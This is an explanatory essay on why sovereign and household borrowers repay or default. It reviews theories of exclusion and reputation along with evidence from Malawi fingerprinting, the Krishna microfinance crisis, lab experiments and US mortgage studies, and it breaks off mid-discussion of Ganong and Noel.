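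Bulow and Rogoff doubt that the threat of exclusion supports much debt. Much of what happens to a small country also happens elsewhere. It can hedge against a fall in its export prices on commodity markets, and even its weather may resemble that of other countries. Predictable seasonal swings need no insurance. As long as a defaulter can come close to matching what its lenders offered, exclusion can support only a small amount of debt.

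Bulow and Rogoff are less sure about what happens when a government knows things that investors don't. Suppose investors can see the country's output but not how much it has invested. They may take a default as a sign that the country has invested too little in its farms and factories, and charge it more for insurance. Bulow and Rogoff think their result would probably still hold, but they don't prove it.

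Banks could also refuse a defaulter's business even though courts would hold them to their contracts. Aguiar and Amador, and also Panizza and colleagues, describe a model by Mark Wright in which banks lend to governments jointly and earn more than they would under full competition. A bank that sells insurance to a defaulter loses its place in later joint loans, so it refuses to sell. This seems plausible for a small group of large banks that meet repeatedly. It seems much less plausible when the defaulter can buy government bonds on an open market, where the seller doesn't know or care who the buyer is.

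Saving also takes self-control. In a model by Manuel Amador, parties take turns in office, and each expects its opponents to spend whatever it saves. No party saves enough to manage without credit, but each hopes to return to power and be able to borrow then. A defaulter is therefore in nearly the same position as the country that can't save, which had $140 and $60 to spend and preferred to repay. Of all the replies, this one relies least on lenders and courts. But it makes repayment depend on a government's lack of restraint, so a country that set up a well-protected savings fund might become a worse credit risk.

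None of these replies has become the standard account. Panizza and colleagues report that many later models went back to assuming that defaulters can't save, because they were built to match other facts, such as the timing of defaults. That assumption is reasonable for studying when governments default, but it leaves open why the threat of exclusion should work.

### A perfect record and a new bank account

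Suppose that the country with alternating harvests has no safe way to save, and has repaid on time for thirty years. A foreign bank then offers it a secure account that creditors can't touch. In the next good year it gains by defaulting, and the gain is the same $5 a year as it would have been after its first loan. The length of its record doesn't enter the calculation. Any government that preferred $115 and $76 to $140 and $60 would have made those thirty years of payments, so the record tells lenders nothing about what it will do when it can have $120 and $81. (A government that would repay whatever the alternative is a different matter, and lenders who can't see a government's type may have reason to value its record.)

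If everyone knew when the account would open, lending would unravel from that date back to the present, as it does for the trader who knows which loan will be her last. An unexpected opening would hurt lenders more, because they would already have lent the $100.

The same account would make no difference to a country that stood to lose $6 a year in trade by defaulting. Its reason for repaying never depended on credit, and $6 is more than the $5 it could gain. Its thirty years of payments still wouldn't prove that it was honest, but lenders could expect it to keep paying as long as the sanction remained a threat, so they would have to watch its trade.

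Suppose the sanction then weakens to $2 a year. The largest debt the country would honor falls from $120 to $40, but it owes $100. If lenders asked it to pay off the extra $60, it would default. They could have reduced the debt gradually while the sanction was strong. Once it has weakened, the best they can do is write the debt down to about $40, which the country would still honor.

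## How repayment changes when exclusion weakens

The country with a new foreign bank account defaults even though its record and character haven't changed. Clean comparisons like this are rare among real governments, because a government that finds a new way to save may also have new leaders or a new export. Smaller borrowers are easier to study. Researchers have changed the consequences of default for farmers in Malawi and for students in a laboratory, and an Indian official abruptly changed them for more than 100,000 microfinance clients. In each case, the borrowers' honesty and patience had little or no bearing on which terms they faced.

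### Recognising a defaulter in Malawi

A lender can exclude a defaulter only if it recognises her when she applies again. The Malawi Rural Finance Corporation, a state-owned lender, relied on its loan officers to remember customers. A typical officer had spent only two years at the branch, and each handled about 100 loans in this project alone. The lender's managers believed that defaulters were borrowing again under other names, but they had only anecdotal evidence.

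Giné, Goldberg and Yang (2012), in *Credit Market Consequences of Improved Personal Identification*, tested fingerprinting as a remedy with 3,206 farmers in 214 clubs who were applying for loans to grow paprika. Every club heard that defaulters would get no more credit and that good borrowers could get larger loans. In half of the clubs, chosen at random, the researchers also took fingerprints and showed the farmers that a computer could identify a member from one thumbprint. Fingerprinted farmers therefore had less chance of defaulting and then borrowing under another name, which worsened their outside option in the repayment condition.

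The 1,147 farmers who took loans borrowed an average of $117 each, as credit for seed, fertiliser and other supplies. To see which borrowers responded to fingerprinting, Giné and colleagues predicted how much each would have repaid without it and sorted them into fifths. Two months after the due date, in the fifth predicted to repay the least, fingerprinted farmers had repaid 92.2 percent of what they owed, compared with 66.7 percent for farmers who had not been fingerprinted.

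Fingerprinting had no clear effect on repayment in the other four fifths of borrowers. The three safest fifths repaid 93 to 95 percent, which left little room for improvement, but the second-riskiest fifth repaid only about 81 percent. Across all borrowers, the share eventually repaid was about 4 percentage points higher with fingerprinting, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

The borrowers rated "riskiest" were mostly those who lived where repayment was poor. Personal traits such as age, schooling and past lateness explained only 5 percent of the variation in repayment, while adding the club's location and the week it joined raised this to 46 percent. A run of bad luck in one place among farmers who were not fingerprinted could therefore look like an effect of fingerprinting. Giné and colleagues checked for this by predicting repayment from personal traits alone. They also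 split the comparison group 1,000 times, using one part to make the predictions and the other to measure the effect. The results held in both checks.

Farmers seem to have changed their behaviour long before their loans were due. The company that bought the paprika sent the proceeds to the lender, which deducted the loan, so a farmer could avoid repaying by selling the fertiliser instead of using it. Among the riskiest fifth of farmers, those who were fingerprinted used about $45 more of purchased supplies on their paprika, nearly double the usual amount, and borrowed about $18 less, though both estimates are imprecise.

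Much of the extra repayment may therefore have come from farmers who took care to have a crop to repay from, like the careful borrowers in Diamond's model. Fingerprinting may also have led fewer farmers to hold back money they already had, but the evidence is only suggestive. When Giné and colleagues compared farmers with similar profits and loans, fingerprinting still seemed to increase repayment by the due date, though by less than it did without this adjustment, and its effect on eventual repayment was no longer clear. In their research review *Microfinance*, Cai, Meki and colleagues (2023) likewise report that making future loans depend on repayment raises repayment and makes borrowers take fewer risks.

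The experiment covered only one season, and loan officers treated both groups alike, so the farmers were responding to what they expected the lender to do. The effect could grow if they later saw the lender identify a defaulter by her thumbprint, or fade if they saw a defaulter avoid being caught.

### A district where everyone stopped paying

On 9 March 2006 the head of the administration in Krishna, a district in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, closed more than 50 branches of two microfinance lenders. He accused them of charging too much interest and using unethical methods to collect debts, and told people to stop repaying. Within two days every borrower had stopped. In *Peer Effects and Loan Repayment*, Breza follows about 115,000 women who had borrowed from Spandana, one of the two lenders. Their loans averaged $170. Almost everyone had been repaying before the announcement, and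 borrowers in neighbouring districts kept repaying after it. In November 2009, 57 percent of the women in Krishna still hadn't paid off their loans.

Spandana normally refused further credit to anyone who defaulted. After the crisis it promised a new loan to every woman who eventually paid, however late, and charged no interest for the delay. Only women who never finished paying still risked exclusion. The weaker threat can't fully explain why so many never finished, since the announcement, hostile newspapers and angry villagers may all have persuaded women that they didn't need to pay. The women also had few new lenders to turn to, because other microfinance companies decided not to expand into the district.

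Comparing women within Krishna gives better evidence. Spandana's loans ran for 50 weekly instalments, after which the customer got a larger loan. Leaving interest aside, a woman with five instalments left on a $170 loan had to pay $17 to qualify for the next one, while a woman with 45 left had to pay $153. The crisis began on the same day for both. Fewer than 20 percent of women who had just started a loan eventually paid it off, compared with more than 60 percent of those near the end. Breza estimates that each additional week completed before the crisis raised the chance of full repayment by about one percentage point.

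Women with longer repayment records were not more likely to repay. Those who had just begun their second loan were much less likely to repay than those about to finish their first, although they had repaid slightly more over the years. Among women at the same point in a loan, those on their second were 4 to 5 percentage points less likely to repay than those on their first. Breza suggests that the promise of future loans may motivate borrowers less as they complete more loans, though women who had borrowed for longer may also have differed in other ways.

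A woman near the end of her loan owed less and was closer to her next loan, so the comparison doesn't show how much each mattered. In the repayment condition, the first is a smaller sum due and the second is a higher continuation value. Having fewer instalments left also made it easier for a poor woman to finish paying.

Other borrowers' repayment also affected whether a woman repaid, but less than it first appears. The women paid their instalments at weekly meetings of a "centre", made up of two to five borrowing groups. Women in centres where everybody else repaid were 64 percentage points more likely to repay than women in centres where nobody else did. But members of a centre also share a village, a loan officer and much of their luck, which could make their repayment similar even if they didn't influence each other. Breza separated the influence of other members from these shared circumstances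 by using the dates of their loans. Members who happened to be close to their next loans when the crisis came had more reason to repay, whatever the woman's own position. Measured this way, full repayment by the rest of the centre raised her chance of repaying by 10 to 15 points. Borrowers elsewhere in the village had no clear effect.

Members' influence on one another worked mainly in the lender's favour. Borrowers were more likely to resume repaying when many others in their centre were close to a new loan, and having many members who had just started a loan did no detectable harm. Spandana had stopped holding members liable for one another's debts, so nobody repaid to avoid covering for a neighbour. Perhaps women were embarrassed to be the last to pay. Seeing a neighbour receive a new loan may also have made them more confident that Spandana would keep its promise.

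### Keeping the money in a laboratory

Brown and Serra-Garcia (2016), in *The Threat of Exclusion and Implicit Contracting*, created their own credit market so they could decide what a defaulter may keep, which real lenders rarely let researchers do. They paired 186 students in the Netherlands and California as lenders and borrowers for seven periods at a time. In each period the lender could lend up to 10 units and name a repayment. The borrower tripled whatever she invested and then chose whether to repay.

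In one version, a defaulter kept the money she had borrowed and reinvested it in every later period, much like the country that lives on its savings in Bulow and Rogoff's proof. In the other, she had to spend everything at once and needed a new loan to invest again.

Suppose the lender offers 10 units every period and asks for 20 back, which splits the profit evenly. A borrower who repays six times and defaults on the last loan earns 6 × 10 + 30, or 90. If she defaults on the first loan and can't reinvest, she gets 30. If she can reinvest, she makes a profit of 20 in each of the first six periods and takes 30 in the last, for a total of 150. She would therefore default on the first loan only if she could reinvest.

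When a borrower can reinvest after defaulting, the lender can either start with a small loan and increase it over time or offer 10 units immediately. On the terms above, the largest loan that gives a self-interested borrower no reason to default before the last period is about 4 units at first and reaches 10 only in period seven. If the lender offers 10 units immediately, only a borrower who cares about fairness would repay, so the lender learns a lot about the borrower from a single repayment. It would learn nothing from the same repayment if the borrower couldn't reinvest, because a self-interested borrower would then repay too.

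| Outcome | Defaulter can reinvest | Defaulter can't reinvest |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted first loans that borrowers repaid | 65% | 84% |
| Relationships with a repaid loan in each of the first five periods | 12% | 48% |
| Average accepted loan | 5.0 units | 6.9 units |
| Lender's income per period (10 without lending) | 10.7 units | 13.0 units |

Default explains only part of the difference between 12 and 48 percent. When defaulters could reinvest, lenders made fewer offers and borrowers turned more of them down, especially small ones. In the first period, these two effects together account for about half of the gap in successful loans.

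Loan growth differed much less between the two versions than the theory predicts. In relationships that lasted at least five periods, the average loan grew from 5.8 to 7.6 units when defaulters could reinvest and from 6.5 to 8.6 when they couldn't. Lenders apparently prefer to start with small loans even when they don't have to. In both versions they offered another loan after about 60 percent of defaults, so exclusion was never as strict as in the calculation above.

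*Debt Enforcement and Relational Contracting* (Brown and Serra-Garcia, 2012), an earlier paper on the first 90 students, gives more detail on when borrowers defaulted. Among borrowers who couldn't reinvest, fewer than 20 percent defaulted in each of the first five periods, and the rate then rose sharply as the end approached. Among those who could reinvest, the rate was about the same throughout. In the first period, these borrowers defaulted on 9 percent of loans of up to 4 units, but on 54 percent of loans of 5 to 8 units and 44 percent of loans of 10. Borrowers in the larger sample also seemed to default more often on bigger loans, but the estimate is imprecise.

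### When another lender can see the default

Past repayment would not have predicted these differences. Three-quarters of the Malawian borrowers had never had a loan before, and farmers with and without fingerprints on file had similar histories. Nearly all the women in Krishna had been paying on time. The students started each relationship with no record. But a record can also deter default, regardless of what it shows about a borrower's character, because she has more to lose if other lenders can see that she defaulted.

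Brown and Serra-Garcia ran another experiment with 144 students, in which two lenders competed for each borrower. Both could see how much she had borrowed and whether she had repaid, as lenders can through many credit registries, so she couldn't hide a default by switching lenders. When defaulters couldn't reinvest, 50 percent of these markets had a repaid loan in each of the first five periods, about the same as with a single lender. When defaulters could reinvest, the share was 35 percent, compared with 12 percent with a single lender.

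This improvement can't all be credited to information sharing, because competition also cut the average repayment that lenders asked for from about 1.9 units per unit lent to 1.3, which made honest borrowing more attractive. No version of the experiment had two lenders who couldn't see each other's records, so it can't separate the two effects. The experiment was also small, and the difference between 35 and 50 percent could be due to chance. Brown and Serra-Garcia calculate that they would have needed more than four times as many groups of students to detect a difference of that size reliably.

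The Malawian experiment is also evidence about information sharing, because the researchers told farmers that a fingerprint would identify them to all the major rural lenders. Malawi had no credit bureau at the time, so the farmers were again responding to an expectation. Only 6.7 percent of them had borrowed from any formal lender in the previous year, so few had much to lose elsewhere, and some of the effect probably came from the prospect of being recognised by this one lender. A credit bureau did open in Guatemala, and Giné and colleagues cite a 2010 study by de Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet which found that it made the credit market more efficient.

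In the model by Ghosh, Mookherjee and Ray, a defaulter loses little unless new lenders recognise her most of the time. A credit bureau that leaves out some lenders, or can't match records to people, may therefore deter few borrowers from defaulting until it fixes most of these gaps.

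## Governments whose hidden type changes

In Malawi and Krishna, the consequences of default changed while the borrowers stayed much the same. The opposite can happen when the borrower is a country, because new leaders can take over its debts and repayment record while the consequences of default stay the same.

In *Reputation and Sovereign Default*, Amador and Phelan (2021) model lending to a country whose government is either a commitment type, which never defaults, or an opportunistic type, which can default whenever it likes. One type replaces the other at random dates, and lenders can't see when this happens. The country's reputation, written ρ, is the probability lenders assign to a commitment type being in power.

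A default cancels the whole debt and brings no sanction, and the government can sell new bonds the same day. Bulow and Rogoff's theorem suggests that lenders would not lend on these terms to a government known to be permanently opportunistic. In the model, they lend because a commitment type may be in power or may come to power later. But only opportunistic governments default, so a default reduces both the country's debt and its reputation to zero. The process then starts again, so debt, bond prices and reputation depend only on the time since the last default.

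The commitment type follows a fixed borrowing rule, borrowing more when its bonds fetch a high price and less when it already owes a lot. An opportunistic government copies this rule exactly, because lenders would treat any departure as proof that it is opportunistic. Lenders can therefore learn a government's type only from whether it defaults.

### What a year without default does to reputation

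Suppose that commitment types replace opportunistic ones at a rate of ε a year, and opportunistic types replace commitment ones at a rate of η. Let h be an opportunistic government's hazard rate of default, its chance of defaulting per year given that it hasn't yet defaulted.

Over a short time Δ, a commitment type is certain to repay and an opportunistic one repays with probability 1 − hΔ. If lenders see no default, Bayes' rule raises the country's reputation to

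ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)(1 − hΔ)) ≈ ρ + ρ(1 − ρ)hΔ

Hidden changes of government add ε(1 − ρ)Δ to this and take away ηρΔ. Dividing by Δ gives

**change in ρ per year = ε(1 − ρ) − ηρ + ρ(1 − ρ)h**

If commitment types run half of 1,000 countries with the same record, and ε is 1 percent, η 2 percent and h 10 percent, then about 50 of the 500 opportunistic governments default in a year and lose their record. Commitment types replace about 5 opportunistic governments, and opportunistic types replace 10 commitment governments. That leaves 495 commitment types among the 950 countries with clean records, or 52 percent. The equation also gives a rise of 2 percentage points (0.005 − 0.010 + 0.025 = 0.020).

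If opportunistic governments never defaulted, the two types would pool and the last term would be zero. Reputation would then drift towards ε / (ε + η), which is one-third here, regardless of the country's record.

### Less risk from a more dangerous government

Lenders lose money only if the government is opportunistic and it defaults, so the hazard they face is (1 − ρ)h, where 1 − ρ is the probability that the government is opportunistic and h is the rate at which opportunistic governments default. Suppose ρ rises from 0.5 to 0.95 while h rises from 10 to 50 percent a year. Among 1,000 countries, 50 of the 500 opportunistic governments default in a year at first, and 25 of 50 do so later. The lenders' risk falls from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, although an opportunistic government is now five times as likely to default.

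Governments with longer records default less often, but this doesn't mean that opportunistic governments become more reliable with time. A lender that thought so would make an expensive mistake if it learned something about the government's type from another source. If a private tip made it think there was an even chance that the government was opportunistic, it should put the default risk at 25 percent a year, which is half of the 50 percent risk for a government known to be opportunistic. The 5 percent it remembered from the last time its belief was 50-50 would be far too low.

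### Why an opportunistic government waits

In equilibrium, an opportunistic government is indifferent between defaulting now and waiting, so it defaults at random. If lenders expected all such governments to default on a certain day, any country that repaid that day would immediately gain a perfect reputation, and an opportunistic government would do better to repay. If lenders expected none of them to default for a while, bonds would sell at high prices and repaying would not improve a country's reputation. Debt would soon grow too large for the country's reputation, and default would become attractive again.

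For the government to remain indifferent between repaying and defaulting, its net inflow from lenders has to stay constant. This inflow is the money it raises from new bonds each year minus its payments on old ones. If it fell, the government would default and start again. But payments grow with the debt, so the price of new bonds has to rise to keep the inflow steady. Prices rise only if lenders expect fewer losses, which requires the government to have a better reputation.

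The following example uses numbers from the working-paper version, Amador and Phelan (2018), *Reputation and Sovereign Default*. The switching rates are 1 and 2 percent, as above. Lenders can earn 1 percent a year without risk, and the country pays off a fifth of its debt each year. Solving the paper's equations gives the following path for a country that doesn't default again.

| Years since last default | Reputation | Opportunistic government's hazard (h) | Hazard lenders face | Debt, share of income | Interest rate |
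|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 14% | 14% | 0% | 14.5% |
| 10 | 17% | 16% | 13% | 10% | 13.1% |
| 20 | 57% | 23% | 10% | 38% | 8.9% |
| 25 | 80% | 37% | 7% | 58% | 6.0% |
| 30 | 98% | About 175% | 4% | 75% | 3.5% |
| 31 and later | 100% | Immediate default | 2% | 78%, rising towards 100% | 3.0% |

The price of a bond that would be worth $1 without risk rises from about 61 cents to 91 cents. In year 20, a country pays about $8.00 on its old bonds and raises about $8.30 from new ones for every $100 of national income. In year 10, both amounts are much smaller, but the difference is still about 30 cents.

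After about 31 years without a default, the country reaches what Amador and Phelan call its graduation date. Lenders are then certain that a commitment type is in power, so further repayments can't improve the country's reputation. Fewer than one in ten countries go 31 years after a default without defaulting again, and the average wait for graduation, including restarts after further defaults, is a little under 200 years.

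### Why the hazard has no ceiling

At the graduation date, lenders are certain that no opportunistic government is left among countries with a record that long. New ones keep arriving at 2 percent a year, so this belief can be correct only if they default as fast as they arrive. By the belief equation, reputation at 90 percent can keep rising only if h is above 19 percent a year. At 99 percent, h has to exceed about 200 percent, and at 99.9 percent about 2,000 percent. (A hazard above 100 percent a year just means a short wait: at 200 percent, the average is six months.)

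The government's own incentives lead to the same result. Until graduation, rising bond prices make up for rising payments. After that, lenders can't become any more confident, so bond prices stop rising. Debt keeps growing, and the net inflow shrinks. An opportunistic government would do better by wiping out the debt and rebuilding its reputation from the lowest level, so it defaults as soon as it comes to power.

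A graduated country still has a 2 percent chance of default each year, because that is the chance that its government changes from the commitment type to the opportunistic type. The expected time to its next default is 50 years. Lenders get no warning from its payments, because the government defaults as soon as its type changes.

### Who pays for the defaults

Each year until they default, opportunistic governments receive about 0.3 percent of national income more from lenders than they pay them. Lenders still break even on average because commitment governments inherit the debt and repay it. In the example, within a year of graduation a commitment government starts paying lenders more than it receives, and the gap eventually reaches about 3 percent of national income a year.

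The amount opportunistic governments can extract therefore depends on how soon a commitment type is likely to replace them. In a simplified version that Amador and Phelan solve exactly, as replacements become rarer, the net inflow shrinks towards zero and the graduation date moves later and later. The inflow is larger when commitment types are more impatient to borrow.

An opportunistic government gains nothing from a better reputation along this path. It gets better terms in year 25 than in year 5, but it also has more debt to service, and the two effects cancel out. The government is indifferent between repaying and defaulting until graduation, when default becomes strictly better.

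### Bad news and good news

Each level of debt on this path corresponds to a particular reputation. In the table, a debt of 38 percent of income corresponds to a reputation of 57 percent. After an unexpected event, a government's debt and reputation may no longer correspond in this way.

If income falls permanently and the same debt now requires a reputation of 70 percent, opportunistic governments default at once with a probability of about 43 percent. This is just enough to raise a country's reputation from 57 to 70 percent if it doesn't default. For lenders, who can't observe a government's type, the chance of an immediate default is about 19 percent. Of two identical countries hit by the same shock, one may default and the other may end up with a better reputation than before. This would help explain why defaults are only loosely related to the state of the economy in Tomz and Wright's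 data.

Good news doesn't have the opposite effect. If income rises permanently and the debt now requires a reputation of only 45 percent, opportunistic governments stop defaulting for a while. Bond prices are higher than usual for that level of debt, and the debt keeps growing until it again matches the country's reputation. While both types repay, repayment doesn't improve reputation, and hidden changes of government move it back towards one-third. After five such years it would have fallen from 57 to about 54 percent, even though the country's repayment record was still perfect.

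### Two earlier models

An earlier paper, *Resumption of Lending in a Reputational Model of Sovereign Debt* (Cole, Dow and English, 1989), uses governments whose hidden type changes to explain why countries that default can later borrow again. In its model, governments are either stable or unstable. An unstable government expects to lose power soon, so it cares less about future credit and is at least as willing to default as a stable one. A default can therefore show lenders that the government is unstable, and they refuse to lend until enough time has passed that a stable government has probably replaced it.

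A new stable government may not want to wait that long. It can reveal its type to lenders by repaying part of the debt on which its predecessor defaulted, which an unstable government wouldn't find worthwhile. Cole and colleagues find that governments made partial repayments in almost all the historical cases of renewed lending they examined. Amador and Phelan's model omits this step, since its defaulters wipe out their debt and borrow again immediately.

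Phelan's *Public Trust and Government Betrayal* (2006) applies the idea to taxes. As Amador and Phelan describe it, a commitment type must tax at a low rate, while the other type can do the same or confiscate the country's entire output. This second type chooses at random between the two for some time and eventually confiscates for certain. A good reputation is valuable in that model because no debt builds up as trust grows.

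### When a government defaults on part of its debt

When governments default, they usually do so on only part of what they owe. The share that lenders lose is called a haircut. Amador and Phelan (2021), in *Reputation and Partial Default*, start from the observation that countries pay higher interest rates after imposing larger haircuts. This seems odd, since a larger haircut leaves a country with less debt and so better able to repay it.

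They suppose that events sometimes force a commitment type into a partial default, so a haircut doesn't prove that a government is opportunistic. Opportunistic governments impose haircuts too, and prefer large ones if everything else is equal. They will choose a small one only if it does less damage to their reputation. If θ is the rate at which commitment types are forced into a haircut of a given size, and α the rate at which opportunistic governments choose it, reputation after the haircut is

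**ρθ / (ρθ + (1 − ρ)α)**

In equilibrium, a haircut takes the country back to the point on its path where its debt was last that small. With the table as a rough guide, a country in year 25 that wipes out a quarter of its debt goes back to about year 21, and its reputation falls from 80 to 63 percent. If it wipes out three-quarters, it goes back to about year 12 and a reputation of 24 percent. If θ is half a percent a year for either size of haircut, lenders' beliefs are right only if opportunistic governments in year 25 choose the small one at a rate of about 1.2 percent a year and the large one at about 6 percent.

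*Partial Default*, by Ríos-Rull and co-authors, finds in 50 years of emerging-market data that partial defaults are frequent and long. Lenders suffer haircuts, but the country's debt grows because the unpaid sums accumulate and the government keeps borrowing. Such a default therefore can't return the country to an earlier, less indebted point on its path.

### Countries that default again and again

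Two facts about government debt prompted the model. *Debt Intolerance* (Reinhart, Rogoff and Savastano, 2003) shows that some countries default repeatedly and others never do. Spain defaulted 13 times between 1500 and 1900. From 1824 to 1999, Venezuela defaulted or restructured its debts nine times. Mexico did so eight times and spent almost half of that period in default or restructuring. India, Korea, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand have no external default on record.

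Repeat defaulters also get into trouble with debts that richer countries carry easily. Reinhart and colleagues call this debt intolerance. For some repeat defaulters, foreign debt may be safe only up to 15 or 20 percent of national income. Mexico's debt was 47 percent of income when it defaulted in 1982, and more than half of the defaults and restructurings in middle-income countries since 1970 began with debt below 60 percent of income.

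Both facts fit the table's general pattern, in which the countries with the least debt pay the highest interest rates and default most often, but the amounts fit badly. In the example, half of the countries that start again default within about five years, when they owe no more than 3 or 4 percent of their income. Among the middle-income countries, only 13 percent of defaults began with debt below 40 percent of income. Amador and Phelan chose their numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not to fit data, and real defaulters rarely start from zero debt. Even so, the model makes small debts look riskier than they have been.

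Time since default is also a weak guide to how much lenders trust a country. In 2002, bankers and analysts rated countries from 0 to 100, with 100 for the lowest risk. Chile, 17 years after its last default or restructuring, scored 66, and Mexico scored 59 after 12 years. Colombia scored only 39 after 57 years, and Turkey 34 after 20. The model would predict a much higher score for Colombia than for Mexico, but these are only four countries in one year, and Colombia may have had other problems.

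Reinhart and colleagues attribute repeated default mostly to weak tax systems and banks, which default weakens further. On this view, countries differ in lasting, visible ways, and a country that defaulted recently is more likely to be one of the weak ones. This would produce much the same pattern as hidden types. In their account, countries graduate after many decades of repaying while keeping their debts low, whereas countries in the model borrow more and more on the way to graduation.

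The data on amounts borrowed favour Reinhart and colleagues. From 1970 to 2000, foreign debt averaged 44 percent of income in nine emerging markets with a history of default and 27 percent in five without one. This isn't a direct test of the model, which is about the difference between recent defaulters and countries that defaulted long ago. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the most trusted borrowers owe the most.

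### What borrowers pay after a default

Michael Tomz's *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), a history of lending to governments over three centuries, finds that investors charged unfamiliar governments more than seasoned ones with good records, and that the extra charge faded as the newcomers repaid. This is consistent with Amador and Phelan's model. In their example, a new country with no debt and an unknown government would have a reputation of about one-third, so it would pay less than a recent defaulter and more than a graduate. Diamond's model, in which types never change, also predicts falling rates for new borrowers, so Tomz's finding is stronger evidence that lenders learn about borrowers than that borrowers' types change.

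Cruces and Trebesch (2013), in *Sovereign Defaults*, measured the haircut in each of 180 restructurings in 68 countries between 1970 and 2010. They found that larger haircuts were followed by significantly higher interest rates and longer periods before the country could borrow again. This challenged economists' long-held belief that defaults hardly affected a country's later borrowing costs. The average haircut was 40 percent, according to Cruces's slides on the paper. A haircut 22 percentage points larger (one standard deviation) was associated with interest rates about 1.6 percentage points higher six to seven years after the restructuring.

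According to the summary of these results in *Sovereign Default and Government Reputation* (Fourakis 2025), a country that had restructured its debt paid an extra 1.5 to 3 percentage points in the first two years, whatever the size of the haircut, and the size began to matter only later. Amador and Phelan's model predicts a difference between larger and smaller haircuts from the start, but it would also predict that the difference grows. In the table, interest rates fall slowly at first and then faster. A country at year 0 pays 1.4 points more than one at year 10. Ten years later, if neither has defaulted again, the gap is 4.2 points.

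The model doesn't explain the longer exclusion, because its defaulters can borrow again immediately. Lenders may be punishing large haircuts as well as learning from them. As Fourakis notes, higher interest rates alone can't distinguish punishment from learning.

### Warnings before the default

Fourakis looks for more direct evidence of learning in the prices of credit default swaps, contracts that insure lenders against default, for 78 countries from 2010 to 2019. When a government's budget deficit was one percent of GDP larger than the International Monetary Fund had forecast, the implied odds of default in later years rose by about 2 percent, even after allowing for the effect on future debt. Unexpected inflation had a similar effect. Investors apparently took both as signs of what kind of government they faced. The effect on the yearly chance of default was tiny for a typical country,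 about 0.06 percentage points, but it was about 0.2 points for the riskiest 5 percent.

This is hard to reconcile with a model in which an opportunistic government reveals nothing about its type until it defaults. Fourakis therefore builds a model in which lenders also learn from a government's borrowing. A "responsible" government is more patient than an "irresponsible" one and finds default more painful, though either may default. Fourakis fits the model largely to Argentina's debt and to the interest rates that Cruces and Trebesch studied. In the fitted model, the responsible type lasts 17.5 years on average and the irresponsible type 15.5 years.

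In the fitted model, an irresponsible government imitates a responsible one while debt is low. As debt grows, imitation requires a larger sacrifice, until the government gives up and borrows heavily. At the start of the period in which a country defaults, lenders put the chance that its government is responsible at only 2.28 percent on average, and immediately after the default they put it at 2.31 percent. They learn almost nothing from the default because the borrowing has already ruined the country's reputation, with most of the damage occurring in the three years before default.

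Fourakis also used the model to estimate countries' reputations from their actual borrowing. Interest rates differed by about 2 percentage points between the worst possible reputation and the best, after controlling for debt and other influences. The model had not been fitted to this relationship, so the result is a real test of the model, although heavy borrowing may also reflect hardship that these controls don't capture.

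The two models imply that lenders should watch different things. If an opportunistic government can copy a trustworthy one's borrowing with little sacrifice, as Amador and Phelan assume, lenders can only watch its payments, which stay perfect until it defaults. If copying requires a large sacrifice, as in Fourakis, lenders can learn more from how a government borrows than from whether it pays. Evidence from swap prices and borrowing favours Fourakis on this point, at least for governments that already owe a lot.

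In Fourakis's model, responsible governments also borrow less when their type is hidden, to show lenders that they aren't the other type. Their debt averages about 17 percent of GDP, compared with about 21 percent if lenders could see the type directly. They account for 2 percent of all defaults when types are hidden and would account for almost 15 percent if types were visible.

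## How much default is a choice

In Amador and Phelan's model, a default proves that a government is opportunistic. Real borrowers also default because they have run out of money, which reveals much less about their character. If most defaults happen for this reason, a lender who assumes that every defaulter is opportunistic will usually be wrong.

A missed payment looks the same whether the borrower can't pay or chooses not to. A mortgage lender knows what a borrower earned when she took out the loan, but usually not whether she has since lost her job, fallen ill or divorced. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2011) add in *The Determinants of Attitudes towards Strategic Default on Mortgages* that people who default strategically have a reason to pretend they can't pay. Researchers can therefore mistake hidden hardship for choice, or believe a false claim of hardship.

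### Asking the neighbours

The fall in American house prices after 2006 gave millions of people a motive to default. By June 2009 about a third of mortgaged homes were "underwater", meaning that the owner owed more than the home was worth. In a quarterly telephone survey, Guiso and colleagues asked 1,000 households how many mortgage defaulters they knew, and how many of those had walked away even though they could afford the payments. From the answers, they estimated that 26.4 percent of defaults were strategic in March 2009 and 35.1 percent in September 2010.

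Only 8.9 percent of homeowners said they would themselves walk away from a home worth $50,000 less than the mortgage if they could still afford to pay, but 23 percent said they would if the shortfall were $100,000. More than four in five thought doing so was morally wrong. People who knew a strategic defaulter were more willing to default and thought lenders less likely to pursue defaulters for the rest of the debt, which suggests that some people weigh the consequences. But the order of the questions affected the answers. When interviewers asked about morality first, 6.2 percent were willing to default at a $50,000 shortfall, compared with 10.6 percent otherwise.

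The bigger problem is that people are judging their acquaintances' finances from outside. A neighbour may notice that a defaulter still has a job but not that she has medical bills.

Payment records can be used to measure strategic default without relying on opinion. The credit bureau Experian and the consultancy Oliver Wyman counted a default as strategic if the borrower went straight from paying on time to 180 days late while keeping up with her other debts. Guiso and colleagues report that 17 percent of American mortgage defaults in 2008 were strategic by this test. But the test can also count borrowers who can't afford their mortgage. Someone whose income has halved may stop paying her mortgage but keep up the much smaller payments on her car loan, because she needs the car to get to work.

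### Looking at household budgets

In *Can't Pay or Won't Pay?*, Gerardi, Herkenhoff and colleagues (2015) used a long-running national survey of families' income, spending and mortgages. For each of 7,404 households between 2009 and 2013, they compared the income left after the mortgage payment with what the family had been spending.

About 38 percent of defaulters could have paid without cutting their spending. Almost 30 percent could have paid only by cutting it below a subsistence level. The remaining third would have had to spend less but could have stayed above that level. Whether they were able to pay depends on how much sacrifice one expects of them.

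Nearly 96 percent of borrowers who had little or no equity but could afford their payments kept paying. So did 80 percent of the households that could pay only by cutting their spending to subsistence level.

Being underwater raises the chance of default most for households that are already short of money. Gerardi and colleagues estimate that raising the loan from 75 to 125 percent of the home's value increases the chance of default from about 3 percent to 5 percent for a household with plenty left after the mortgage payment. For a household with little left, the chance rises from 10 percent to 17 percent.

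### Defaulters with no reason to walk away

In *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?*, Ganong and Noel (2023) allowed for hardship that researchers can't see. They linked the mortgage and bank records of 3.2 million borrowers and looked first at defaulters whose homes were worth more than their loans. Negative equity can't explain these defaults, so Ganong and Noel assume that they were caused by some hardship, such as a job loss or an illness. Many owners with positive equity do miss payments, because selling a house takes time and an unemployed owner may be unable to borrow against it.

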